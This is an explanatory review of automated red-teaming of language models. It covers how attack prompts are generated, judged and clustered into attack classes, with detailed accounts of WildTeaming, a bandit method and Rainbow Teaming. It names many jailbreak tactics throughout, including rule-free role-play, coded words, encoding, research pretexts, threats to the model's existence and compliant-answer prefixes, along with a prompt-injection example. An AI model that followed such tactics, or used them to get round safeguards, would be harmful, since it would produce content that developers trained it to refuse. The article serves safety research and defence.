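# Automated discovery and clustering of attack classes for red-teaming language models

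## What attack classes are and how clustering produces them

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out when it produces harmful output, so that its developer can fix it. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the forbidden answer anyway. An attack prompt is a single input that a person or program writes to try to get such an answer. An attack class is a named group of attack prompts that supposedly work in the same way, such as prompts that ask the model to play a character who has no rules. A tactic is a single trick within a prompt, and one prompt may contain several.

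Red teams used to write attack prompts by hand. Since 2022 they have also used language models to generate thousands of prompts, too many for people to read, so software now does much of the sorting. The usual tool is clustering, a family of methods that group similar items without a predefined list of groups.

Jailbreaks still work on many systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the larger ones.

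### Attack success rate

Red teams usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as eliciting the forbidden behaviour. The judge may be a person, a search for typical refusal phrases, a classifier (a model that labels text as safe or unsafe), or a general-purpose language model with written instructions.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated judges from this literature on the same 1,040 model responses. The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and on which of two models had produced the responses. One judge rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second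 as more vulnerable, while the first author's labels showed little difference (4.2% against 5.0%). Those labels come from one person, so they aren't ground truth, but the judges disagree with each other regardless.

Most pipelines keep only the prompts judged successful, so a classifier's mistakes can affect which attack classes they find. One widely used classifier in the comparison missed 16 of the 26 successes that human labelers recorded against the second model, and 14 of those 16 were requests for misinformation such as fake news. A red team that relied on this classifier would have lost those 14 prompts before clustering.

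### Why a red team wants classes

A high ASR can come from one trick repeated many times, and a developer can't tell this from the ASR alone. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to write questions that would provoke another into offensive replies. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. In the most aggressive setting, the attacking model drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had converged on variations of asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

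Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case for classes in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written for the industry consortium MLCommons. Part of their case is that anyone who claims to have tested a model thoroughly needs a list of the kinds of attack that exist, or at least of the kinds the test included. Without one, well-publicised styles such as role-play fill the test set, and less visible ones, such as encoding a request in another notation, hardly appear. It also becomes hard to tell whether a model has improved or the mix of attacks in the test has changed.

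Classes also help developers diagnose weaknesses and direct defences. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template attacks, along with attacks that wrap the request in some other structure, had the highest mean success rates. Knowing this gives a developer a much better idea of where to look than the overall figure of 18.65% does. A developer who trains a model to refuse one jailbreak also needs to know whether the repair stops similar attacks. If the class is sound, the red team can test this by holding back some of its attacks and trying them after the repair.

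This approach depends on the attacks in each class working alike. If a class groups unrelated attacks, testing a few of them reveals little about the rest, and the tests cover less than claimed.

### Hazard, mechanism and generator

An attack prompt's label can describe the hazard (the kind of harmful content or outcome the attacker wants), the mechanism (how the text gets around the model's rules), or the generator (the person or algorithm that produced the text).

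*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) describes a harmless case in which a developer builds a translation app by instructing a language model to translate English sentences into Spanish. A user then types an English sentence that asks for the word "Hello" in Hindi. The app should translate that sentence into Spanish. If it answers in Hindi, the user has replaced the developer's task with another.

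This prompt is classed as performance degradation (Rao and colleagues' term) under a hazard scheme, because the app stops doing its job but nothing worse happens. It is classed as direct instruction under a mechanism scheme, because the user just states a new task, and as hand-written under a generator scheme. Small changes to the case change one of these labels but not the others.

| Version of the prompt | Hazard | Mechanism | Generator |
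|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for Hindi in plain words | Performance degradation | Direct instruction | Hand-written |
| The user encodes the same request as a string of letters and digits | Performance degradation | Encoding | Hand-written |
| A language model arrives at the plain wording after several attempts | Performance degradation | Direct instruction | Iterative rewriting by a model |
| A user asks in plain words for the developer's hidden instructions | Information leakage | Direct instruction | Hand-written |

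Rao and colleagues call hazard and mechanism (in their terms, intent and technique) orthogonal dimensions, because the same technique can serve many harms and several techniques can lead to the same harm. The two MLCommons papers also distinguish hazards from attacks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) survey prompt injection attacks, in which text from a user or a document overrides an application's instructions, as in the translation app. Their survey, *SoK*, also separates out the generator, which it calls the search method, and delivery, meaning whether the text arrives in a chat message, an email or a web page.

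The generator is perhaps the easiest of these to mistake for a mechanism, because the names of well-known attack algorithms sound like kinds of attack. In PAIR, one language model proposes an attack, sees how the target responds, and edits the attack. One run might end in a role-play prompt and the next in an appeal to false authority, so calling a prompt "a PAIR attack" identifies how it was produced but not why it worked.

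Even a consistent scheme for classifying attacks by mechanism is hard to apply to real prompts. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of them and found that attacks usually combine several techniques. A method that puts each prompt into exactly one group must either ignore all but one of its techniques or create a new group for every combination.

### The pipeline

Most automated systems for finding attack classes follow roughly the same steps, though some skip a step or change the order.

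1. Collect or generate prompts. They may come from paid attackers, public competitions, logs of ordinary chatbot use, or a language model that writes them on request.
2. Keep those that succeed. The system sends each prompt to a target model and a judge scores the response. This can remove nearly everything: in two public prompt-injection competitions that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. It also ties the result to one target, since an attack that fails on this model might have worked on another.
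3. Describe or embed the survivors. The system either turns each prompt directly into numbers or first has a language model write a description of the tactics in it and turns the description into numbers.
4. Group them by similarity.
5. Name the groups. A person or a language model reads some members of each group and writes a name and, in careful work, a definition.
6. Remove duplicates. Two groups may have different names and describe the same trick, so *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), for example, compares definitions instead of names.

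A plausible name from step 5 is weak evidence that the class exists, because a language model can write one for almost any collection of texts, including texts with nothing in common.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text. A model called an encoder computes embeddings so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. One can think of each embedding as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.

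The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For embeddings a and b with n entries each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The similarity is 1 when a and b point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if embeddings had two entries instead of several hundred, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Many encoders produce embeddings of length 1. The squared distance between two such embeddings is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so ranking neighbours by distance or by cosine gives the same order.

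Grouping prompts by meaning is a problem for red teams because prompts with similar meanings can use different attack mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a general-purpose encoder places a text by its topic and request, which may not match how the attack works. Two prompts about the same crime may land side by side although one uses role-play and the other a false claim of authority. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) clustered the embeddings of harmful requests about cyberattacks, with no jailbreak around them. Narrow topics such as password cracking and the secret recording of keystrokes each fell mainly into a single cluster, while broad ones such as malware spread over several. The encoder therefore sorted requests by hazard rather well when the hazard was narrow.

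Several methods can make the embedding reflect an attack's mechanism more strongly. One is the description in step 3, provided that it leaves out the topic. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) uses the difference between the embeddings of the bare request and the full attack prompt, since the shared topic should cancel out and leave what the jailbreak added. Damianakis and Psounis instructed an encoder to represent how a prompt is constructed rather than what it asks for. They then clustered the results without labels and compared the clusters with their own taxonomy. Agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, clearly better than with the same encoder without the instruction, though this comparison takes their taxonomy as the standard.

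### What decides the number of clusters

Every clustering method has at least one setting that controls how many groups it produces, and the analyst chooses that setting, so the software cannot determine by itself how many attack classes exist.

In k-means, the analyst sets the number of clusters, k, directly. The algorithm places k centre points among the embeddings, often at random. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances from the embeddings to their centres. The analyst cannot choose k by minimising this sum, because adding centres can always reduce it further, until every prompt has its own cluster and the sum is zero. *The Art of the Jailbreak* set k to 14 because it had 14 predefined categories to compare with.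 Another weakness is that k-means assigns every prompt to a cluster, even an attack unlike all the others.

Density-based clustering finds crowded regions separated by emptier space. In DBSCAN, the best-known version, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An embedding with enough neighbours inside the radius counts as part of a dense region, dense regions that touch merge into one cluster, and anything outside them is left unassigned as noise. The data and these two settings determine the number of clusters. HDBSCAN, a later variant, tries a range of radii instead of one and keeps the clusters that persist over much of that range. The analyst still sets the minimum cluster size. For a red team, the noise category keeps odd prompts out of the attack classes, but it also catches rare new attacks, which may be the most valuable finds.

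Threshold-based merging is the simplest method. The analyst sets a threshold, and the software merges items whose embedding similarity exceeds it; *WILDTEAMING at Scale* uses 0.75. The number of classes depends on the threshold and on whether every pair in a class must pass it. Suppose the embeddings of three tactics, A, B and C, point in directions of 0, 35 and 70 degrees. The similarity is 0.82 between A and B and between B and C, but only 0.34 between A and C. At a threshold of 0.75, software that merges along chains puts all three in one class, although A and C have little in common. Software that requires every pair to pass makes two classes, with B joining either A or C. At a threshold of 0.85, both methods make three classes.

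The methods also differ in how the number of classes changes as prompts accumulate. K-means keeps it at k. With a fixed threshold, each new prompt that is not close enough to an existing one starts a new class, and the method does not limit the total.

### The first clusters and maps of attacks

Two papers from 2022 introduced most of these ideas to red-teaming. Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote half a million questions for the chatbot to answer. A classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, which left 18,444 successful questions to explain.

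To cluster these questions, the researchers averaged the FastText embeddings of the words in each one. They then ran k-means with 100 clusters, which averaged about 184 questions each. One cluster held questions about what the chatbot would do if it faced no consequences, and another held questions about embarrassing moments. The researchers concluded from such clusters that the chatbot went along with dubious premises and answered some personal questions in a vulgar way. They proposed adding examples to its training data or instructions that show a speaker rejecting the premise or declining to answer. They would have been unlikely to think of this fix from a single failing question. Averaging word embeddings ignores word order, so the clusters could reflect only vocabulary and topic. That was enough for short, ordinary questions, but it would work poorly for jailbreaks that depend on the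 structure of a long prompt.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack chatbots in conversation and collected 38,961 attacks. They took embeddings of the attacks from inside one of their own language models and reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. They then marked and labelled groups on the resulting map by hand, so the number of groups depended on their judgment. One group contained 916 attempts to obtain personal information, which led the researchers to build a filter for such data before they published the collection.

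The labels on the map, which also appear in a short Anthropic memo on the research, include identity theft, animal abuse, doxxing and misinformation. Nearly all of them name hazards, but one is closer to a method of attack and covers offensive terms that start with a given letter. According to the paper, some crowdworkers, who earned more by finishing faster, produced such attacks by reusing one template and changing the words in it.

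Ganguli and colleagues also tried a fixed list of 20 topics. Reviewers tagged 1,000 of the attacks with up to two topics each and often chose "Other", which the researchers took as a sign that no fixed set of tags was likely to be complete. Clustering has gaps too, because it cannot recover a class that is absent from the data. In informal tests, the researchers had found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked, yet the published collection contained no attacks of this type. They suggested combining the two approaches, using a taxonomy to guide attackers and open-ended attacks to find what the taxonomy lacks.

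## WildTeaming: attack classes mined from chat logs

Clustering can't find a kind of attack that nobody in the data tried, as the gap in Ganguli and colleagues' collection showed. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* looks for missing attacks in the logs of ordinary chatbot use, where some users try to get around the chatbot's rules without being hired to. The researchers, from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, found these users' prompts a surprisingly rich source of tactics. Their system, WildTeaming, extracts tactics from the logs, merges the duplicates, and then combines tactics into new attack prompts.

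### From chat logs to 35 seed tactics

WildTeaming starts from two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers kept single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. They included flagged replies because the tool sometimes misses subtly worded unsafe requests.

Many flagged messages simply ask for something forbidden. To remove these, the researchers sent every message to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that drew an answer the classifier Llama Guard labeled harmful. They reasoned that even light training teaches a model to refuse crude requests, so a message that still drew a harmful answer probably contains a trick.

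The filter lets some plain requests through, because a weakly trained model answers those too. One of the tactics the researchers later listed is to ask for something harmful and rare without disguising the request. The filter also drops any jailbreak that worked on the original chatbot but fails on Tulu2-7B.

The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and wrote down 35 seed tactics, each with a definition and an example. Many are familiar, such as having the model play a bot without rules, replacing sensitive words with code words, or hiding the request inside a translation task. Others, such as asking politely or asking for a particular style, also describe innocent messages.

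Some seeds are much more specific than others. Four seeds each put the request into a different format (a conversation, a play script, JSON or CSV), while a single seed covers every kind of detailed backstory. Another seed, role-play as a sexual character, mixes the attack mechanism with the hazard. This unevenness carries over into the automated steps that follow.

### How GPT-4 extends the list

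For each of the 16,854 prompts, GPT-4 first writes out the plain request that the prompt conceals. It then compares the request with the prompt and lists the tactics that turn the first into the second. Its instructions include the existing tactics and their definitions, and it can propose a new tactic if none of them is similar. For each tactic it lists, GPT-4 copies the excerpt that shows the tactic and explains how it works there. It also defines any new tactics.

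The excerpts make the labels easier to audit, since a person can check whether the quoted words show the tactic. However, the paper doesn't report how often people agreed with GPT-4.

GPT-4's instructions also include a worked example, in which a user claims to be helping research on hate speech and asks for more abusive emails like one that a friend received. The sample answer lists five tactics in this short prompt. Three are seed tactics: a backstory, an example of the harmful text and a good cause. Two are new: casting the model as a research assistant and claiming that the task meets its ethical guidelines. A human reader could reasonably count the good cause and both new tactics as one, because all three rest on the pretext of legitimate research. The example therefore shows GPT-4 how to split tactics finely, and the instructions call for an exhaustive list.

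As the paper describes it, GPT-4 works from the seed list and not from its own earlier proposals, so it can define the same new trick many times in different words. The next step has to merge these duplicates.

### Why the researchers merged definitions instead of names

The researchers embedded the definitions with the Nomic Embed encoder and clustered them at a similarity threshold of 0.75. They used definitions rather than names because they noticed that tactics with drastically different names could have the same definition. For example, GPT-4 might call one tactic "professional pretext" and another "workplace cover story", but define both as presenting the request as part of someone's job.

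A second advantage of definitions over the full prompts is that they usually leave out the topic of the request. But words such as "model", "harmful" and "request" appear in a large share of the definitions, which may make unrelated tactics look similar. The paper doesn't specify whether every pair in a cluster must pass the threshold or whether a chain of similar definitions is enough.

### The counts, and the comparison with other sources

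GPT-4 found 105,438 tactics in the 16,854 prompts, counting repeats, an average of 6.26 per prompt. Merging reduced them to 5,688 clusters. The researchers also counted tactics in nine other sources: three collections of jailbreak templates (DAN, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust), three sets of automatically generated attacks (PAIR, TAP and PAP), and three public datasets for safety training (HH-RLHF, Safety-Tuned Llamas and Safe-RLHF).

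| Source | Prompts | Clusters | Tactics per prompt | Tactics, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both logs together | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 | 105,438 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 3,903 | 6.93 | 62,218 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 2,526 | 5.49 | 43,220 |
| DAN | 666 | 510 | 6.57 | 4,378 |
| TrustLLM | 1,400 | 280 | 3.24 | 4,531 |
| DecodingTrust | 5 | 5 | 1.60 | 8 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 | 1,854 |
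| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.68 | 1,861 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 3.93 | 1,564 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 66 | 1.77 | 884 |
| Safety-Tuned Llamas | 500 | 66 | 1.82 | 911 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 84 | 2.07 | 1,034 |

The researchers conclude that the logs contain the richest set of tactics. The logs did yield the most clusters, but they also supplied at least 12 times as many prompts as any other source, and a larger sample nearly always yields more clusters. DAN produced 510 clusters from only 666 prompts, or 0.77 per prompt, against 0.34 for the logs. But this ratio favors smaller samples, because repeats accumulate as a sample grows. Comparing samples of equal size would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

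The number of tactics per prompt depends much less on sample size. The logs contain considerably more tactics per prompt than the three automated methods produce, and slightly fewer than DAN.

The safety-training rows give some idea of how often GPT-4 overcounts tactics. The researchers describe Safety-Tuned Llamas as mostly plain harmful requests, which should contain few tactics or none. GPT-4 still found 1.82 per prompt, so some of the 6.26 per prompt it found in the logs are probably not real tactics either.

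### Do the sample clusters look distinct?

The paper's appendix shows five clusters with some of the definitions in each. The table below paraphrases them and picks out the definition that fits each cluster least well.

| Cluster | What most of the definitions describe | Definition that fits least well |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | Placing the request in an imaginary setting | None |
| Rule-breaking character | Having the model play an AI without ethical limits | Threatening the model's existence |
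| Harmful behaviour on command | Telling the model outright to produce harmful content | Giving the model a role that encourages harm |
| Several identities | Creating several characters within one model | Giving the model a detailed harmful persona |
| Euphemism | Replacing explicit words with softer or coded ones | Setting up a scale of explicitness |

Only the fictional-scenario cluster holds together well. Its seven definitions are close to rewordings of each other, which is what merging should produce.

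A more serious problem is that the rule-breaking cluster puts threats to shut the model down under a role-play label, which hides them. These threats use pressure and don't need a character, so a red team might want to test them separately.

The opposite error also occurs, with the tactic of giving the model a role split across three of the five clusters. The role definition under "harmful behaviour on command" would fit at least as well under "rule-breaking character", and so would the harmful persona. Three of the five definitions in the euphemism cluster specifically mention sexual content, so the same trick applied to drugs or weapons might have been put in another cluster.

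A reader can't reliably tell some of these five examples apart, even though the researchers presumably chose them to illustrate the method. Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate for 5,688 clusters, and a proper check would need to do more than read definitions to test whether the clusters are distinct.

The count of 5,688 is therefore the number of groups one encoder made from GPT-4's definitions at one threshold. It is good evidence that users disguise requests in many more ways than the 35 seeds describe. The new tactics include adding a content warning before the harmful material, claiming that the target of the harm has consented, and hiding the harm in humour.

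One mechanism can occupy several of the 5,688 clusters, so the number of separate mechanisms may be smaller. It may also be larger, because a cluster can hide a distinct tactic and, as the researchers acknowledge, the two logs may not cover everything that real users try. The 20 largest clusters hold only a small fraction of the tactics, which the researchers take as a sign of diversity, but the distribution would look much the same if the clustering threshold had split a few common tactics into hundreds of pieces.

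The count also doesn't show which tactics work. Each prompt got a harmful answer from Tulu2-7B, but the prompts contained about six tactics on average, and the mining step doesn't test which of them caused that answer. A useless tactic that often appears beside an effective one therefore gets its own cluster.

### How WildTeaming builds new attacks

To build an attack, WildTeaming takes a plain harmful request and draws several tactics at random. An attacking model, usually the open-weight Mixtral-8×7B, receives the request with the tactics' definitions and rewrites it using as many of the tactics as it can. One filter then rejects rewrites that have drifted from the original request, and another rejects those that have lost too much of the harmful intent to pose a risk. After a rejection, WildTeaming starts again with new tactics.

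In the main experiments, WildTeaming drew three tactics at random and always added a fourth, which ends the prompt with the opening words of a compliant answer. The researchers kept this tactic constant because PAIR, the method they most wanted to compare with, relies on it heavily.

The attacking model doesn't always use every tactic it receives, so the tactics assigned to a prompt may not match the finished text. When they don't match, classifying prompts by assigned tactic groups them more by what the model was told to do than by how the attack works.

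### How the researchers score diversity

The ASR doesn't show whether a method can find a second attack on the same request, so the researchers also measured how many different attacks it finds. For each request they allowed 30 attempts. ASR@i is the share of requests for which the method finds i unique successful attacks within those attempts, and the main diversity score averages this for i from 1 to 5:

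diversity score = (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + ASR@3 + ASR@4 + ASR@5) / 5

A method that finds one attack for every request but never a second scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%. AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, scored between 19.4% and 20.0% on four open-weight models, so it almost never found a second attack.

Attacks count as "unique" if their embedding similarity is below 0.75. The same cut-off determines whether two tactic definitions belong in one cluster, but here it applies to whole prompts. The researchers also report the average similarity among the first five successful attacks on a request, the average among all successful attacks, and the number of tactic clusters those attacks contain.

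The researchers ran the comparison on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The targets were four open-weight models and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results describe models of 2023–24, not current systems. The table shows three of the six targets. They could not run AutoDAN on the GPT models because it needs access to a model's internal probabilities.

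| Target | Method | ASR | Diversity score | Similarity, first five | Similarity, all | Tactic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 0.722 | 0.527 | 55 |
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 0.790 | 0.530 | 27 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 0.972 | 0.969 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 | WildTeaming | 92.5% | 65.8% | 0.733 | 0.526 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 88.7% | 61.2% | 0.798 | 0.530 | 26 |
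| GPT-4 | WildTeaming | 79.9% | 60.1% | 0.731 | 0.530 | 39 |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 78.6% | 44.9% | 0.802 | 0.538 | 29 |

WildTeaming and PAIR have similar attack success rates, but WildTeaming has a higher diversity score on every target, with leads from 4.6 percentage points on GPT-3.5 to 28.6 on Vicuna-7B. Part of this lead comes from PAIR's design, since PAIR normally revises a prompt until it succeeds and then stops. The fixed tactic explains little of the lead, since WildTeaming still scored 80.5% against PAIR's 56.1% in a smaller test on Vicuna-7B without that tactic.

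The paper reports the score only at a cut-off of 0.75, and the size of WildTeaming's lead probably depends on that choice. The average similarity among the first five successful attacks is about 0.79 to 0.80 for PAIR and 0.72 to 0.73 for WildTeaming, so the cut-off falls between them. At 0.85, many more of PAIR's attacks would presumably count as unique and the lead would shrink, while at 0.65 both methods would score low.

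Across all successful attacks, the two methods have almost the same average similarity. Most pairs in that pool are attacks on different requests, so their topics keep similarity low whatever tactics they use. WildTeaming's advantage is therefore finding several attacks on the same request, which helps a developer check whether fixing one jailbreak leaves others open.

The number of tactic clusters is a poor measure of diversity. AutoDAN's successful attacks on Vicuna-7B are nearly identical, yet they contain 36 clusters, more than PAIR's 27, probably because AutoDAN keeps reusing long prompts that each contain many tactics. The count also tends to rise when WildTeaming uses more tactics in each attack. In the smaller test, it rose from 30 clusters with one random tactic to 42 with six, while the diversity score stopped improving after four tactics.

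WildTeaming can draw on thousands of clusters, but its successful attacks contained only 39 to 61, depending on the target. The sample was small but large enough to include several hundred tactics, so attacks built from nominally different tactics may look alike once a model has written them.

### The WildJailbreak training set

The researchers used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses for safety training. It has four parts:

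- 50,050 plain harmful requests, paired with refusals;
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers;
- 82,728 harmful requests that WildTeaming rewrote as jailbreaks, paired with refusals;
- 78,706 harmless requests that WildTeaming rewrote in the same style, paired with helpful answers.

The harmless parts teach a model not to refuse a request just because it mentions a sensitive subject or reads like a jailbreak.

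WildTeaming built each harmful jailbreak by combining two to seven tactics, all drawn from the 500 most frequent clusters. It left out the other 5,188 clusters, about 91% of the total. The researchers didn't need these rarer tactics for their main practical use of the collection, but the tactics may still matter to a red team looking for new attacks.

To test WildJailbreak, the researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on general instructions with and without 200,000 of its examples. The baseline used the standard Tulu 2 instruction data, which already includes some refusals.

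| Test | Baseline | With WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain HarmBench requests | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| ASR, DAN jailbreaks | 49.7% | 14.0% |
| ASR, new WildTeaming jailbreaks | 60.4% | 1.7% |
| Refusals of harmless WildTeaming prompts | 1.6% | 1.6% |

General ability hardly changed. The two jailbreak rows show how far the repair extends beyond the attacks in the training data. The WildTeaming test prompts contain new requests, but they come from the same 500 clusters and rewriting method as the training data. More of the DAN prompts, which come from elsewhere, still succeed.

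A model trained only on the plain requests in WildJailbreak still failed on 57.5% of the new WildTeaming jailbreaks. A model trained without the harmless examples refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. Training on rewritten prompts clearly helps, but the experiments vary the type and amount of data, not the number of tactic clusters, so they can't show whether 500 clusters work better than the original 35 seeds.

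Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) reused the tactics in *The Art of the Jailbreak*. They applied 912 strategies from WildJailbreak to each of 125 harmful requests, which produced 114,000 prompts. They criticise WildTeaming for not assigning its jailbreaks to attack classes, and they sort their own into 14 hazard categories, such as phishing and malware. Six language models vote on the category of each plain request, and all 912 rewrites of that request get the same category. The sorting can show which strategies suit which hazard, but not whether two of the 912 strategies are the same.

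### A bandit that learns which tactics to combine

WildTeaming picks tactics at random and doesn't use past successes to guide later choices. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the bank Capital One, replaces the random choice with one that improves over time. It uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from the WildTeaming data. Combining one request with two tactics already gives more than 8 trillion possibilities, far too many to try them all.

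Their method is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among many options and learns from the result of each choice. In the main experiments, each attempt combines one request with one tactic:

1. The system draws 500 random combinations and represents each by the embeddings of its request and its tactic, shortened to ten numbers apiece.
2. For each combination, a small neural network predicts the chance of success, μ, and the algorithm estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. The system then draws a score at random from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
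3. The combination with the highest score goes to the attacking model, which writes the prompt.
4. The target responds, the classifier Llama Guard 2 judges the response, and the network updates its predictions.

The random draw in step 2 keeps the system exploring, because an unfamiliar combination has a large σ and occasionally gets a high score even if its μ is modest. The system never reuses a successful combination, so the network has to find similar ones. It can do this because one success raises its predictions for combinations with similar embeddings.

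Zymet and colleagues tested an exploratory setting and an aggressive one, which favours combinations like those that have already worked. Each run had 10,000 attempts.

| Target | Random choice (WildTeaming) | Exploratory bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

These ASRs depend on a single automated judge, and all three targets are open-weight models that were already old in 2026. The system more than doubled WildTeaming's ASR, as Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports, but only in the aggressive setting, whose successful attacks were also more alike. The exploratory setting improved the ASR by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, with about the same average similarity as random choice.

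The researchers then clustered the exploratory bandit's successes against Llama-3-70B, which involved 1,321 different requests and 1,414 different tactics. Using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15, they grouped the requests into 14 topics and the tactics into nine families. The four largest families are fictitious framing (30.8%), role-playing (26.7%), obfuscation (22.3%) and legitimisation (9.3%). The largest topics are mental health, fraud and cybercrime, and medical misinformation.

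The nine families are compatible with WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters. The families come from successful attacks on one model, and HDBSCAN excludes any group with fewer than 15 members, whereas WildTeaming counted small clusters too. The counts also depend on the settings and the amount of data. The aggressive bandit had nearly three times as many successes against the same model, and its requests formed 24 topics instead of 14. Nine families are few enough for a red team to read, name and test one by one.

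Help Net Security notes that these categories match those in the original WildTeaming work. The match is weak confirmation, because the bandit chose from the same list of tactics and could hardly have found a family outside it. The boundaries are also loose. The example for the financial fraud topic is a request for details of a named executive's investments, which would fit the privacy topic better.

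The aggressive bandit gradually concentrated on certain topics but kept using almost as many different tactics as random choice did, about 480 in every 500 successful attacks against Mistral-7B. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets' defences may depend on the kind of request rather than the kind of tactic. Duplicates in the tactic list could also explain the result. If many of the 13,311 entries are rewordings of each other, the bandit gains nothing by preferring one to another, and its choices will look varied even when the attacks work in the same few ways.

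## Rainbow Teaming and abstractive red-teaming: categories fixed in advance or found by search

WildTeaming collected thousands of tactics from chat logs, far more than a person could check. A red team can avoid this by choosing the categories first and then searching for attacks that fit them. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford, did this with ten hazards and ten attack styles, searching for one strong attack prompt for each of the 100 combinations.

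*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for the categories themselves. The system, developed largely in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks for kinds of ordinary user query that make a model misbehave.

### Quality-diversity search and the archive

Ordinary optimisation looks for the single best solution. In red-teaming this can mean one trick repeated many times, as with Perez and colleagues' "invisible" questions. Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. It needs a fitness function f, which measures how well a prompt x works, and a descriptor d, which assigns the prompt to a kind z. For every z, the search tries to solve:

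maximise f(x) over all prompts x with d(x) = z

The designer of the search decides what the kinds are, and the search only fills them.

Rainbow Teaming builds on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites stores solutions in an archive, a grid with one cell for each kind of solution. It repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, alters it, measures the new solution's fitness and determines which cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a less fit solution, the new solution takes that cell.

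In Rainbow Teaming's main experiments, the two sides of the grid are:

- **Hazards:** violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud and scams, cybercrime and hacking, and terrorism.
- **Attack styles:** slang, technical terms, role-play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios, and uncommon dialects.

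This separates hazard from mechanism, which WildTeaming's seed list didn't always do. But categories within each list overlap. Most fraud involves criminal planning, and a prompt in an uncommon dialect may well contain slang. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories aren't mutually exclusive and that the archive could therefore fill up with nearly identical prompts.

### How a cell changes

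To begin, a language model writes prompts for each hazard and rewrites them in the different styles. The system then repeats five steps:

1. **Selection.** It draws a parent prompt at random from the archive and, separately, a target cell. It favours cells whose current prompt has low fitness, which here means a low probability that the classifier Llama Guard calls the response unsafe.
2. **Mutation.** Llama 2 70B rewrites the parent to fit the target cell's hazard and then rewrites the result to fit the style. The instructions for each style include examples that the researchers wrote by hand.
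3. **Similarity filter.** The system compares the new prompt with its parent using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. It discards prompts that are too similar, about 24% of the total at the cut-off of 0.6.
4. **Response.** The target model answers the new prompt.
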